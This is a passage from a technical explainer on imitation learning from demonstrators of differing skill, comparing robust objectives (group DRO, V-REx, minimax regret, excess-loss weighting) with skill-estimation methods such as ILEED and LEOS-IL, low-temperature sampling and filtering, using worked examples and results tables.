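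The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that V-REx makes the same mistake as group DRO if β is large enough. The total risk is 0.33 for the prediction 0.3 and 0.51 for 0.6, a difference of 0.18. The variances of the risks are 0.015625 and 0.000025, a difference of 0.0156. V-REx switches to 0.6 once β exceeds 0.18/0.0156, or about 11.5. Pooled training with equal weights selects 0.3, so a designer would do better in this example without a robust objective.

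The problem gets worse if the model can predict any number. Group DRO then predicts 0.5, the random operator's average, and gives the steady operator no weight. Pooled training and minimax regret both predict 0.3, halfway between the two averages. As β grows, the V-REx prediction rises from 0.3 towards 0.6125, where the two risks are equal. Once β exceeds about 22, the steady operator's weight is negative and the prediction is above 0.5, so any further increase in β makes the prediction worse for both operators.

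### When minimising regret chooses worse

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which minimax regret makes the worse choice. There are three candidate models and two groups. (The risk of 0.51 stands for any value slightly above 0.5.)

| Model | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |

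Minimax regret selects model 2, whose worst regret is 0.5. Group DRO selects model 3, which is arguably the better choice because it is only 0.01 worse than model 2 on group 1 and 0.5 better on group 2.

Model 1 is useless for group 2, but its zero risk on group 1 raises the other two models' regret there. Without model 1, the best risk on group 1 would be 0.5, model 3 would have a worst regret of 0.01, and minimax regret would select model 3. A model like model 1 may have overfitted, according to the paper, in which case its zero risk is not a realistic standard. But two operators with incompatible habits could produce the same pattern without overfitting, because a policy that imitates one of them perfectly must imitate the other badly.

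Minimax regret is thus suitable when groups differ mainly in noise and one model can serve them all reasonably well, but less so when the best models for different groups have little in common.

### Estimating the lowest achievable risk

The lowest achievable risk is not known exactly, so it has to be estimated. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang et al., 2024) fits a separate model to each labelled group and subtracts that model's average loss on the same data from the group's risk. This suits a multi-demonstrator dataset because the labels already exist. The paper applies the method to data from hundreds of kidney transplant centres. With that many groups, the paper also proves a guarantee for new groups that resemble the observed ones, which group DRO's bound on mixtures of observed groups does not provide.

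They warn against using one arbitrary baseline for every group. Some earlier methods subtract the risk of a fixed model, which pulls the solution towards that model. This is harmless only if the model is reasonable.

Fitting each group separately introduces its own bias when the group is small. Suppose that a demonstrator's actions follow a linear rule plus noise, and the designer fits 20 coefficients to 100 independent records. The expected loss on those records is 20% below the true noise level, because the fit has absorbed some of the noise. The demonstrator's regret will then be too high, and the objective will count some of the noise as learnable. Measuring the loss on held-out records has the opposite bias, because a model fitted to 100 records predicts new ones worse than the best possible model would. The designer may then mistake a learnable demonstrator for a noisy one. Either bias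 could be large with steps from 50 demonstrations, because those steps are far from independent.

Computing cost is another limit. Six extra models are affordable for six operators, but a company with records from 10,000 drivers may not want to train 10,000 models. Hastings and colleagues avoid the separate fits by training an opponent to find patterns in the model's errors. For each group, the opponent looks for a function f that maximises

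average of 2(y − h(x)) f(x) − f(x)²

If f can take any form, the maximum equals the average squared distance between h and h₀. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 in the two-operator example. Its errors on the random operator average −0.1, so the opponent does best with f = −0.1 and scores 2 × 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.01. On the steady operator, the opponent scores 0.25. The random operator's noise adds nothing to the score, because it is as likely to be positive as negative and no function of x can predict it. Training then reduces the largest score, which here leads to a prediction of 0.3.

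Regret can also apply to policies instead of demonstrators. Agarwal and Zhang consider a model that predicts the reward of a single decision from fixed records. Using this model to compare many policies requires accurate predictions for the actions each policy would take. Agarwal and Zhang propose making each candidate policy a group by weighting every record by π(a|x)/μ(a|x), where μ is the policy that produced the data. An action that a candidate takes three times as often as μ did gets three times the weight. This addresses the new policy's behaviour more directly than weighting demonstrators does. But the weights become extreme for actions that are rare in the records, and the method would be harder to extend to tasks with hundreds of steps.

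### Excess loss in practice

Large systems usually train a single *reference model* on all the data instead of using the separate fits. They then compute each group's excess loss, which is the current model's loss minus the reference model's. A high excess loss means the reference model learned something that the current one has not. Purely random data has a high loss under both models, so its excess loss is close to zero.

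The method comes from language modelling. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained a 280-million-parameter reference model on a dataset with 22 kinds of text. They then trained a second model of the same size with group DRO on its excess losses over the reference model. They averaged the group weights over the run and used the averages as the proportions of each kind of text to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with the dataset's default proportions, and it reached that model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Finding the weights took 8% of the computing needed to train the large model.

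The large model predicted every kind of text better, including those whose weight had fallen, such as scientific papers from one archive, whose share fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The researchers suggest that both very easy and very random text need few examples, which leaves more room for text in between. The weights also depend on the model used to find them. A search with a model of 1 billion parameters put most of the extra weight on a different collection of web text.

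Group DRO's weighting algorithm requires losses that are never negative, so DoReMi sets negative excess losses to zero, token by token. This brings back some of the effect of noise. If the two models' losses on random text differ by +0.2 half the time and −0.2 the other half, the true excess is zero, but the average after clipping is 0.1.

Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, adapted the recipe to robot demonstrations:

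1. Rescale the actions in each group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then sort each number into bins.
2. Train a reference policy on the pooled data by behaviour cloning, and keep the latest version that has not overfitted to any group.
3. Train a second policy with group DRO on the excess loss, log π_ref(a|s) − log π(a|s).
4. Average the group weights over training, discard the second policy, and train the final policy by ordinary cloning with the averaged weights.

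They discard the second policy because models trained directly for the worst case often do worse overall. The final policy can also be larger or of a different type.

Binning matters because the type of model determines what counts as noise. Suppose that an operator reaches left (−1) or right (+1) equally often. With squared error, a policy that outputs one number does best by predicting 0, and its loss is 1, the same as for pure noise with a variance of 1. A policy that gives a probability to each of 16 bins can assign one half to each of the two bins the operator uses, and its loss is log 2, or 0.69. If actions are instead spread evenly at random over all 16 bins, its best loss is log 16, or 2.77. Binning therefore distinguishes an operator who uses two good methods from one who acts at random. In the Re-Mix experiments, estimating the weights with continuous actions led to significantly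 worse policies.

### A test with pure noise

To show why rescaling matters, Hejna and colleagues built a group that no policy could learn. They replaced the actions in part of a real robot dataset with random numbers from a normal distribution. They then ran group DRO on this noise group and a group of real demonstrations, rescaling the real actions in two different ways.

| Rescaling of the real actions | Weight on the noise group | Weight on the real group |
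|---|---|---|
| To a range from −1 to 1 | 0.943 | 0.057 |
| To mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.158 | 0.842 |

With the first method, the real actions were smaller on average than the random ones, so their losses were smaller too, and the random actions got 94% of the weight. Matching the two distributions changed only the units of the actions, but it cut that share to 16%.

The test is less clear as evidence for excess loss. The paper describes it as ordinary group DRO on raw losses, but attributes the result to the inability of both the policy and the reference model to fit the noise, which would be relevant only if the test used excess losses.

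Rescaling each group's actions separately makes sense when the groups are different robots with different controls. The six operators in the Square data all steered the same arm, so their commands already have the same units. Separate rescaling would erase the real difference in speed between them, and it would be unclear which operator's scale to apply to the outputs of a final policy trained on the rescaled commands. If losses need balancing, it is safer to rescale each operator's actions only while estimating the weights and to train the final policy on the original commands.

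### Evidence from real robots

Hejna and colleagues tested the full method on 11 robot datasets with a total of 350,000 demonstrations. On average, policies trained with the Re-Mix weights outperformed those trained on the pooled data by 38% and those trained with weights chosen by human experts by 32%. These are apparently percentage points, since the expert weights beat pooled training by 6%. When the researchers used each set of weights to select a quarter of the data for training, success rates were 82.5% for Re-Mix, 52.5% for the expert weights and 37.5% for pooled proportions. Each method had only 10 trials per task on a handful of tasks, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

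On another dataset, collected with one type of robot in 32 scenes, Re-Mix made no notable difference when all the data was available. The researchers suggest this was because the policy could already fit every scene well.

The weights give mixed support to the idea that excess loss identifies useful data. Re-Mix cut the share of one dataset, which mostly contains grasping attempts by imperfect automatic policies, from 24.9% to 12.1%. But it raised the share of another from 3.4% to 16.3%, probably because that dataset's actions had an unusual distribution even after rescaling. The researchers say that such an increase is not necessarily desirable.

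In *ProMix*, Sima, Xue and Guo (2026) provide the clearest evidence that the reference model itself matters. They used 9,500 demonstrations in seven groups, such as opening doors with one robot and stacking cups with another. The researchers found the group weights with a small model of 15 million trainable parameters, then used those weights to train a policy with 50 million. They also repeated the search without the reference model, which amounts to group DRO on raw losses, and without a term that spreads the weights out.

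| Method | Average success | Success on the worst group | Effective number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68.4% | 51.4% | 7 |
| Full ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% | 3.5 |
| Without the reference model | 72.4% | 54.2% | 2.3 |
| Without the spreading term | 73.8% | 48.7% | 1.4 |

The last column converts the entropy of the weights, which the paper uses to measure how concentrated they are, into the number of equally weighted groups that would have the same entropy. Without the reference model, the weights concentrated on noisy groups, and success on the worst group fell by 14.3 points, even though this version had 50% more training steps for its search. Using raw losses therefore lost most of the benefit, but it still did slightly better on both measures than equal weights, which involve no robust objective.

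The spreading term adds λ times the entropy of the weights to the quantity they are chosen to maximise. The best weight for a group i with excess loss gᵢ is proportional to exp(gᵢ/λ). The researchers chose λ = 0.1, so a group whose excess loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. Without the term, the group with the highest excess loss gets all the weight, however small its lead.

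Removing it left 1.4 effective groups and lowered the worst group's success rate to 48.7%, 2.7 points below equal weights. That gap could easily be chance. Each figure comes from five training runs, with 20 trials for each of 15 tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly across groups, that is about 214 trials per group, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points for a success rate near 50%. The falls of 14.3 and 19.8 points from the full method are too large to be chance.

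In the same comparison, the researchers' own version of Re-Mix reached 74.8% on average and 65.4% on the worst group. The difference in the averages is within the margin of error, so the main advantage of ProMix is that its search takes less compute. It took 11 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 192 for a full-scale Re-Mix search for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The weights that the small model found also improved a policy of that size.

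### From robots and tasks to skilled and unskilled people

The groups in these experiments are robots, tasks and scenes, so we can only infer that the results apply to differences in skill. The argument about noise still applies, because it does not depend on why some groups are noisier. But the benefit may not be as large, because door-opening and cup-stacking data from different robots differ far more than six people's demonstrations of the same task. A few dozen demonstrations per person may also be too few to measure excess loss accurately.

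Excess loss measures whether behaviour is learnable, not whether it is good. A novice who knocks the nut off the table in the same way every time is easy to predict. If the reference policy has learned this habit and the current policy has not, the excess loss is high and the novice gets more weight. The correction therefore keeps a cloned policy from trying to fit random behaviour, but preventing it from learning bad behaviour requires separating skilled from unskilled behaviour. This is much less of a concern for an environment model, which is trained to learn exactly how the nut falls.

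Whether behaviour looks random also depends on what the model observes. A pause may seem random from a single state but be predictable from the last ten steps. If the policy has a memory, the reference model needs the same memory. Otherwise, the policy's improvement will appear as negative excess loss, and training may give less weight to demonstrators whose behaviour the policy could still learn better.

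### When the reference model is poor or overfitted

An overfitted reference model has a loss near zero on its training data, so subtracting that loss leaves the excess loss almost equal to the raw loss. Robot datasets are small enough for this to happen easily. Hejna and colleagues normally stop training the reference policy when its loss on held-out data begins to rise, at about 150,000 steps in one experiment. When they used a checkpoint from 50,000 steps later, the final policies' performance fell by more than 15% on average.

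A reference model that is too weak causes the opposite error. Sima and colleagues illustrate excess loss with two groups. Group A is pure noise, so no model can get its loss on A below 0.90. On group B, the current model has a loss of 0.60, the reference model has 0.50, and 0.20 is achievable. Weighting by raw loss puts all the weight on A. The excess losses are 0 for A and 0.10 for B, so weighting by excess loss correctly favors B. But when the current model's loss on B reaches 0.50, the excess becomes zero, although the loss could still fall by 0.30. If the reference model had a loss of 0.60 on B, the method would never have given B priority.

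This matters for demonstrators because a pooled reference model has the same faults as pooled training. In the invented table of losses, the pooled model underfits demonstrator C, so if it is the reference, C's excess loss is zero as soon as the new model does equally badly on C. The next table shows the weights under V-REx with β = 5, starting from the pooled model. One version replaces each risk in the variance penalty with the excess over the best available model, which is either the pooled model or one trained on that demonstrator alone, whichever has the lower risk.

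| Demonstrator | Raw risk | Excess over the best available model | Excess over the pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1 |
| C | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1 |
| D | 1.34 | 0.83 | 1 |

Using raw risks gives the learnable C and the noisy D the same extra weight. Measuring risks against the best available model gives extra weight only to C. Measuring them against the pooled model makes every weight 1, so the penalty initially has no effect.

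With only a handful of demonstrators, it therefore makes sense to train a separate model for each, with early stopping, and use the lowest loss that any model achieves on held-out trajectories. When there are too many demonstrators for that, a reference model larger than the final one should fit fewer of them poorly, but is more likely to overfit. The spreading term offers some protection if the reference model is bad for one group, but Sima and colleagues say it does not fully prevent the weights from collapsing when the reference model fails badly.

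### Preference data from different groups of people

The same problem arises when language models learn from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In 2024, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues applied group DRO to such data in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. On survey answers from five countries, their method improved both loss and accuracy for the worst-off country. It does not correct the losses for noise, and they report little advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, tested the same kind of weighting on groups of similar texts rather than groups of people. When the mix of groups changed, accuracy on the worst group was 76.8%, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training, and on a second language model both methods got 83.4%. Adding protection against altered prompts and uncertain preferences raised the 76.8%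 to 81.7%. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data may not remove the uncertainty in people's preferences. *RE-PO* (2025) takes the opposite approach to group DRO and gives less weight to annotators who seem unreliable. With judgements from 227 people, it raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of answers, from 36.7 to 41.1. However, a person with unusual but consistent preferences may seem unreliable when compared with the majority. A model fitted to that person's own judgements could show that they are consistent, if there are enough of them.

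## Separating skilled from unskilled behaviour instead

Correcting for noise does not stop a cloned policy from learning a novice's bad habits. To get a policy that puts the nut on the rod, the designer can instead look for the skilled actions in the records and give the others less weight.

Separating skilled from unskilled behaviour usually moves the weights in the opposite direction from group DRO, which gives more weight to the demonstrator the model predicts worst. In the ten-decision example, one demonstrator decides correctly 90% of the time and the other 30%. Group DRO produces a clone that is right only half the time, while copying the skilled demonstrator alone would give 90%. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in recommendation systems, where optimising for the worst case reduces accuracy because the methods do not account for noisy samples in the training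 data.

Separating skilled from unskilled behaviour is difficult because nobody has marked the skilled actions. Pan and colleagues review methods that need confidence labels, a few quality ratings, or people's preferences between pairs of demonstrations. D-REX instead creates its own ranking by adding increasing noise to a cloned policy and assuming that noisier versions are worse. ILEED and LEOS-IL try to use little more than the demonstrators' identities.

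### ILEED: estimating skill and policy together

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, fit one good policy π and, at the same time, a skill level ρₑ(s) between 0 and 1 for each demonstrator in each state. With K possible actions, their model of demonstrator e is

πₑ(a|s) = ρₑ(s) × π(a|s) + (1 − ρₑ(s)) / K

A demonstrator with a skill of 1 follows the good policy, and one with a skill of 0 acts at random. When actions are continuous, lower skill means a wider spread around the good policy's actions.

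The skill level comes from two lists of numbers. One describes how much each of several hidden abilities matters in state s, and the other describes how good demonstrator e is at each ability. ILEED takes the dot product of the two lists and squashes it to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy π and both lists to minimise the average of −log πₑ(a|s) over all the records. Afterwards the designer keeps only π. If every skill level is fixed at 1, the method is ordinary cloning.

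The ten-decision example shows how likelihood alone can identify the skilled demonstrator. The calculation, which is not from the paper, assumes that each decision has two options and that each demonstrator has one skill level throughout. If π favours the correct option, the model can match the skilled demonstrator's 90% exactly. It can't match the unskilled demonstrator's 30%, which is worse than chance, so its best fit for that person is random choice, and the average loss is 0.51. If π favours the wrong option, the model can match the unskilled demonstrator, but its best fit for the skilled one is random choice, and the average loss is 0.65. The first loss is lower because the skilled demonstrator is more consistent, so ILEED learns to favour the correct option.

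But the data do not determine how good π is. A policy that is right 90% of the time, combined with a skill of 1, fits the skilled demonstrator exactly as well as a perfect policy combined with a skill of 0.8. Over ten decisions, the first policy succeeds 35% of the time, while the perfect policy always succeeds. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy is the only solution under certain conditions, which include knowing which abilities each state requires. Their analysis also assumes that every demonstrator sometimes visits every state.

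Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED beat the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings and improved final reward by 7% on average. In a small grid world with moving obstacles, they trained it on ten programs, one that acted well 99% of the time and nine that acted almost entirely at random. ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1, and cloning scored 0.18. When all ten programs acted well 99% of the time, cloning scored only 0.63, compared with 0.94 for ILEED. Much of ILEED's advantage in that case must come from removing small amounts of noise, since there were no unskilled demonstrators to discount.

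The Square results point the same way. These are success rates for cloning with memory, copied from the 2021 study, and for ILEED.

| Operators in the training data | Cloning with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

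ILEED's results give little support to the idea that estimating skill caused its gains. It gained about 7 points when the two operators had similar experience, about 4 when the data mixed two levels of experience, and nothing with all six operators. If it worked by telling skilled operators from unskilled ones, it should have helped most when the data contained both. Each figure averages three runs, so individual differences are uncertain.

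ILEED did rank five groups of players in the correct order in a separate test on chess endgames. Its estimates rose from 0.921 for the lowest-rated group to 0.933 for the highest, though the differences are tiny and the top two groups are almost tied.

The researchers did not use skill levels that vary by state for any of these results, because they found no benefit from them. Such skill levels mattered only in a test with three consecutive tasks and three demonstrators, each an expert at one task. When the demonstrators acted well 1% of the time outside their own task, ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When they acted well half the time outside it, ILEED scored 0.86 and the best demonstrator scored 0.90.

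### LEOS-IL: finding skill by guessing who acted

ILEED treats unskilled behaviour as random, but people often make the same mistakes repeatedly. LEOS-IL, the method that Pan and colleagues presented in 2026, allows for this. It assumes that there is one optimal policy and one suboptimal policy, and that each demonstrator's records are a mixture of the two:

pₑ(s, a) = αₑ × p_opt(s, a) + (1 − αₑ) × p_sub(s, a)

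Here αₑ is demonstrator e's skill, the fraction of their records that come from the optimal policy. The suboptimal policy can be anything, but it is the same for every demonstrator.

LEOS-IL trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced a record. Suppose two demonstrators have skills of 0.9 and 0.3 and supplied equally many records. A record that is certainly optimal came from the first with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. A certainly suboptimal one came from the first with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5%. The probability that the classifier assigns to the first demonstrator therefore lies between 12.5% and 75%, and its position in that range shows how likely the record is to be optimal. If both demonstrators had the same skill, this probability would be 50% for every record, whether or not it was optimal.

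This conversion requires the skills, which are also unknown, so the algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Guess a skill between 0.1 and 0.9 for each demonstrator at random.
2. Train the classifier, using the guessed skills to convert its output into an optimality score for each record.
3. Set each demonstrator's skill to the share of their records that score above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If the skills end up almost equal, start again from new guesses.
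5. Show an expert a few records and ask whether the scores are right.

Step 5 is necessary because the formula is symmetrical. Swapping the two policies and replacing every αₑ with 1 − αₑ describes the same data equally well, so the algorithm can separate the records into two groups but can't determine which is the skilled one. If most of the expert's answers contradict the scores, the designer reverses all the scores. Pan and colleagues used five questions, but a single question worked about as well.

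Everything up to this point uses only fixed records and the expert's answers, but in the next stage LEOS-IL lets a new policy act in the environment. It uses reinforcement learning to maximise a reward of −log(1 − f), where f is the optimality score. As the policy visits new states, the algorithm retrains the scoring model on the policy's own behaviour, which it treats as suboptimal, and reselects the highest-scoring share k of the demonstrations. This labelling is correct at first but becomes wrong as the policy improves, so the reselection has to stop once the selected set stabilises. The schedule has 200 rounds of 15,000 training steps, or 3 million steps, compared with 30,000 recorded steps. That many steps is feasible in a simulator but rules the method out for the medical example. A designer could try running this stage inside a learned environment model, but the policy might then exploit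 errors in both the model and the scores.

### How well LEOS-IL separates the records

Pan and colleagues built their demonstrators by mixing records from an early and a final version of a trained policy. In one test, the skills of the six demonstrators were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other, they ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, so only a tenth of the records were optimal. The table includes GAIL, an older method that also acts in the environment and is trained to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the demonstrations.

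| Task and range of skill | Cloning | ILEED | GAIL, all records | LEOS-IL | GAIL, optimal records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 to 0.9 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer, 0.1 to 0.9 | 21 | 17 | 77 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d, 0.1 to 0.9 | 308 | 440 | 949 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant, 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
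| HalfCheetah, 0.05 to 0.15 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer, 0.05 to 0.15 | 28 | 34 | 37 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 to 0.15 | 437 | 605 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL came close to GAIL trained only on optimal records, which a designer could not normally pick out. It did much better than GAIL trained on all records, which shows that trials in the environment are not enough without the separation. The comparison with cloning and ILEED is less fair, since neither can run new trials in the environment. On Swimmer with the wide range of skill, ILEED's best policy at any point in training scored 345, more than LEOS-IL's 305, but further training ruined it, and finding that policy would have required the true reward.

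With the wide range of skill, the scoring model sorted more than 99.9% of the records correctly before any trials. The narrow range was much harder, because knowing who produced a record helps less when the demonstrators' skills are similar. On Ant, the model ranked the demonstrators correctly but overestimated each one's skill by about 0.1, and only 52% of the records it labelled optimal were optimal. Refinement through trials raised this share to 98%. Without reselection, the final score was 3,316 instead of 5,932.

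The method also needs a good guess of how much of the data is optimal. Pan and colleagues set k to the true share. In the narrow test on Ant, where that share is 0.1, a k of 0.05 worked equally well, but a k of 0.2 cut the score to 1,757. A designer who doesn't know the share should therefore guess low.

A conference abstract by Pan and colleagues mentions guarantees of convergence and of recovering the optimal policy. The theorem in the full paper is narrower because it assumes perfect scores and a condition that stops a policy from earning more reward by repeating a few high-scoring actions. In practice, LEOS-IL reached 90% of the optimal policy's score on Ant with the wide range of demonstrator skill, but only 55% on HalfCheetah.

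The biggest doubt is whether LEOS-IL would work on human data. The six test demonstrators fit the model exactly because they all drew on the same two policies. But if two equally good operators approach the nut from different sides, a classifier can easily tell them apart, so LEOS-IL may label one approach optimal and the other suboptimal. The expert's answers can't correct this because neither approach is worse. In the Square data, operators differ most obviously in speed, which is related to skill but is not the same thing.

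### Choosing the most likely action

A designer can sometimes get better behaviour from a pooled clone by changing how it chooses actions, without estimating anyone's skill. A clone normally picks each action with its predicted probability. *Low-temperature sampling* raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Setting τ to 1 gives ordinary sampling, and as τ approaches 0 the clone almost always takes the most likely action.

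In the ten-decision example, the pooled clone gives the correct option a probability of 0.6.

| Temperature | Chance of a correct decision | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 84% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 100% |

The skilled demonstrator gets all ten decisions right only 35% of the time. At a low temperature the clone beats both demonstrators, because it in effect picks the majority action at each decision, which is always the right one, by 60 to 40.

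Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a change of this kind is necessary in a simple setting where every demonstrator contributes equally many records for every input. Ordinary sampling from a perfect clone then earns the demonstrators' average reward, which cannot exceed the best demonstrator's. Low-temperature sampling can exceed the best demonstrator's reward, even when there is only one demonstrator, if that demonstrator's mistakes are random.

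To test whether sampling at low temperature lets a model play chess better than the players it learned from, researchers trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the next move in games from a set of about a billion played online. Each model saw only players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. Lowering the temperature raised the expected chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, which fits the idea that it removes occasional blunders.

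The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its data was less varied, and they found that stronger players chose less varied moves in common positions. On this view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a small model which is not given the board position cannot play above about 1500, whatever its training data.

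Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later controlled the errors directly in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then generated text from simulated experts who each had some of the facts wrong. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a language model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. The experts' errors were independent by design, so the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives and the right answer was usually the most common.

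### When demonstrators share their mistakes

Real errors are often not independent, and Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts tend to share misconceptions. Suppose one skilled demonstrator decides correctly 90% of the time and three unskilled ones 30% of the time, each supplying equally many records. The clone gives the correct action a probability of 45%. If each unskilled demonstrator tends to make a different mistake, no wrong action gets more than about 18%, and the most likely action is still correct. If all three make the same mistake, the wrong action gets 55%, and a low-temperature clone makes it every time, whereas ordinary sampling would still be right 45% of the time.

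ILEED does somewhat better here because it accounts for demonstrators' consistency as well as their numbers. By the same calculation as before, with two options per decision, it picks the correct one when there are at most four such novices per skilled demonstrator. With five, it also picks the wrong one.

Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a clone to surpass its sources, in which people supply more data about the things they know best. For two experts A and B, the average of this product has to be positive:

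(r_A(x) − r_B(x)) × (g_A(x) − g_B(x))

Here r is an expert's average reward on input x and g is the expert's share of the records for that input. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model trained on text from both will mostly copy lawyers on legal questions.

Physical tasks can reverse this condition. Novices supply most of the records of dropped nuts because they are bad at holding them. After a drop, the clone therefore mostly copies novices, even though an experienced operator might recover better.

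### Optimistic objectives and hard filtering

If the records include a measure of success, the designer can write the search for good behaviour as group DRO in reverse. Let rᵢ be the score of demonstration i out of N. *Optimistic* distributionally robust optimisation chooses the weights that give the best result:

max over w of Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, where Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and every wᵢ is between 0 and 1/(κN)

The cap prevents all the weight from going to one demonstration. The optimal weights give the largest allowed weight to the top share κ of the demonstrations and nothing to the rest, which is *hard filtering*. Suppose ten demonstrations take 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 18, 20, 25 and 30 seconds, and κ is 0.3. The optimistic weights select the three fastest, which average 9 seconds. Minimizing over the weights instead of maximizing selects the three slowest, which average 25 seconds. With κ = 1, every demonstration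 counts equally.

Replacing the cap with a term that spreads out the weights, like the one in ProMix, lets slower demonstrations keep some weight.

The score has to measure success, not prediction loss, because an objective that keeps the lowest-loss records favours whatever the model already predicts well, including a novice's habitual mistakes.

Optimism is also riskier than pessimism. *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out of Sample* compares worst-case and best-case objectives with the plain average, which corresponds to pooled training. It shows that considering both always makes it possible to beat the average on new data, but that optimistic solutions are the most sensitive to errors in the model. The Square task illustrates one reason. Some of the fastest demonstrations will be ones in which a careless push happened to land the nut on the rod. A policy trained on demonstrations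 filtered for speed would learn that push, which may not land the nut again.

### What filtering throws away

Filtering is most harmful in situations where skilled demonstrators have no records. If the better, okay and worse pairs each give 100 demonstrations and drop the nut in 4%, 20% and 40% of them, the full dataset contains 64 demonstrations with a dropped nut. Keeping only the better pair's demonstrations leaves 4 of these, so a policy cloned from the filtered dataset will have almost no examples to follow when it drops the nut.

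Scoring records individually may not solve this. LEOS-IL scores each state-action pair by how likely the optimal policy is to produce it, so the score depends on the state as well as the action. If that policy never drops the nut, picking it up again scores zero however well the operator does it. LEOS-IL can still learn to recover during its trials, because recovery leads back to states with high rewards, but a clone trained offline on the high-scoring records cannot. ILEED has an advantage here because it compares actions within a state, although it has little to compare if only novices visit that state.

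Bad actions are also informative in themselves. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, study policies that move towards recorded actions with good estimated results and away from those with bad ones. For a policy that outputs an average action with a fixed spread, let m₊ be the average of the good actions, m₋ the average of the bad ones, and c the total weight of the bad actions divided by that of the good. If c is below 1, the policy settles at

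m₊ + c/(1 − c) × (m₊ − m₋)

Suppose good attempts approach the nut at 10 cm a second and bad ones at 14. Filtering gives a speed of 10. With c = 0.2, the policy slows to 9, which might well be better. With c = 0.5 it slows to 6, and with c = 0.9 the formula gives −26, so the arm moves away from the nut.

Huo and colleagues found this rise and fall in a simulated task whose best action lay beyond the average of the good ones. A little negative feedback worked better than filtering, but too much made the policy collapse. The collapse came mainly from bad actions far from those the policy would currently take. In this kind of policy, the push away from a bad action grows with the policy's distance from it, so each push makes the next one stronger. Their remedy keeps nearby bad actions at full weight and reduces the weight of distant ones exponentially.

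A small language model trained this way solved 15.7% of arithmetic puzzles within eight attempts, compared with 14.0% for a model trained only on correct answers. Both figures are the best results from tuning runs with two seeds, so the gain is uncertain. The method also needs a reliable estimate of which actions were bad, and the demonstrators' identities alone do not provide one.

### Choosing between equalising and filtering

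Whether to separate skilled from unskilled behaviour depends first on what the component predicts. An environment model should learn from all the demonstrators' data, including accidents. If excess losses stay high for some demonstrators, the designer should use a robust objective to reduce them.

A policy meant to succeed should learn mainly from good behaviour. If the records include a trustworthy measure of success, filtering or soft weighting by that measure is simpler than estimating skill. Otherwise, ILEED is an option for purely offline work, and LEOS-IL is an option when trials are safe and the demonstrators plausibly share one good way and one bad way of doing the task. Low-temperature sampling is very easy to try alongside any of these, but it is dangerous where most demonstrators may share a mistake.

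Before discarding demonstrations, the designer should check which situations would disappear from the data. If only novices dropped the nut, the designer should keep their successful recoveries in the policy's training set, even when discarding the rest of their demonstrations.

An offline system with both an environment model and a policy can use both approaches. The designer trains the model on data from all six operators, clones a starting policy from the best behaviour, and improves that policy inside the model with a penalty for moving too far from the clone. None of the studies described here tests this exact combination, so it needs the same checks as any other design.

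## Checking whether the safeguard worked

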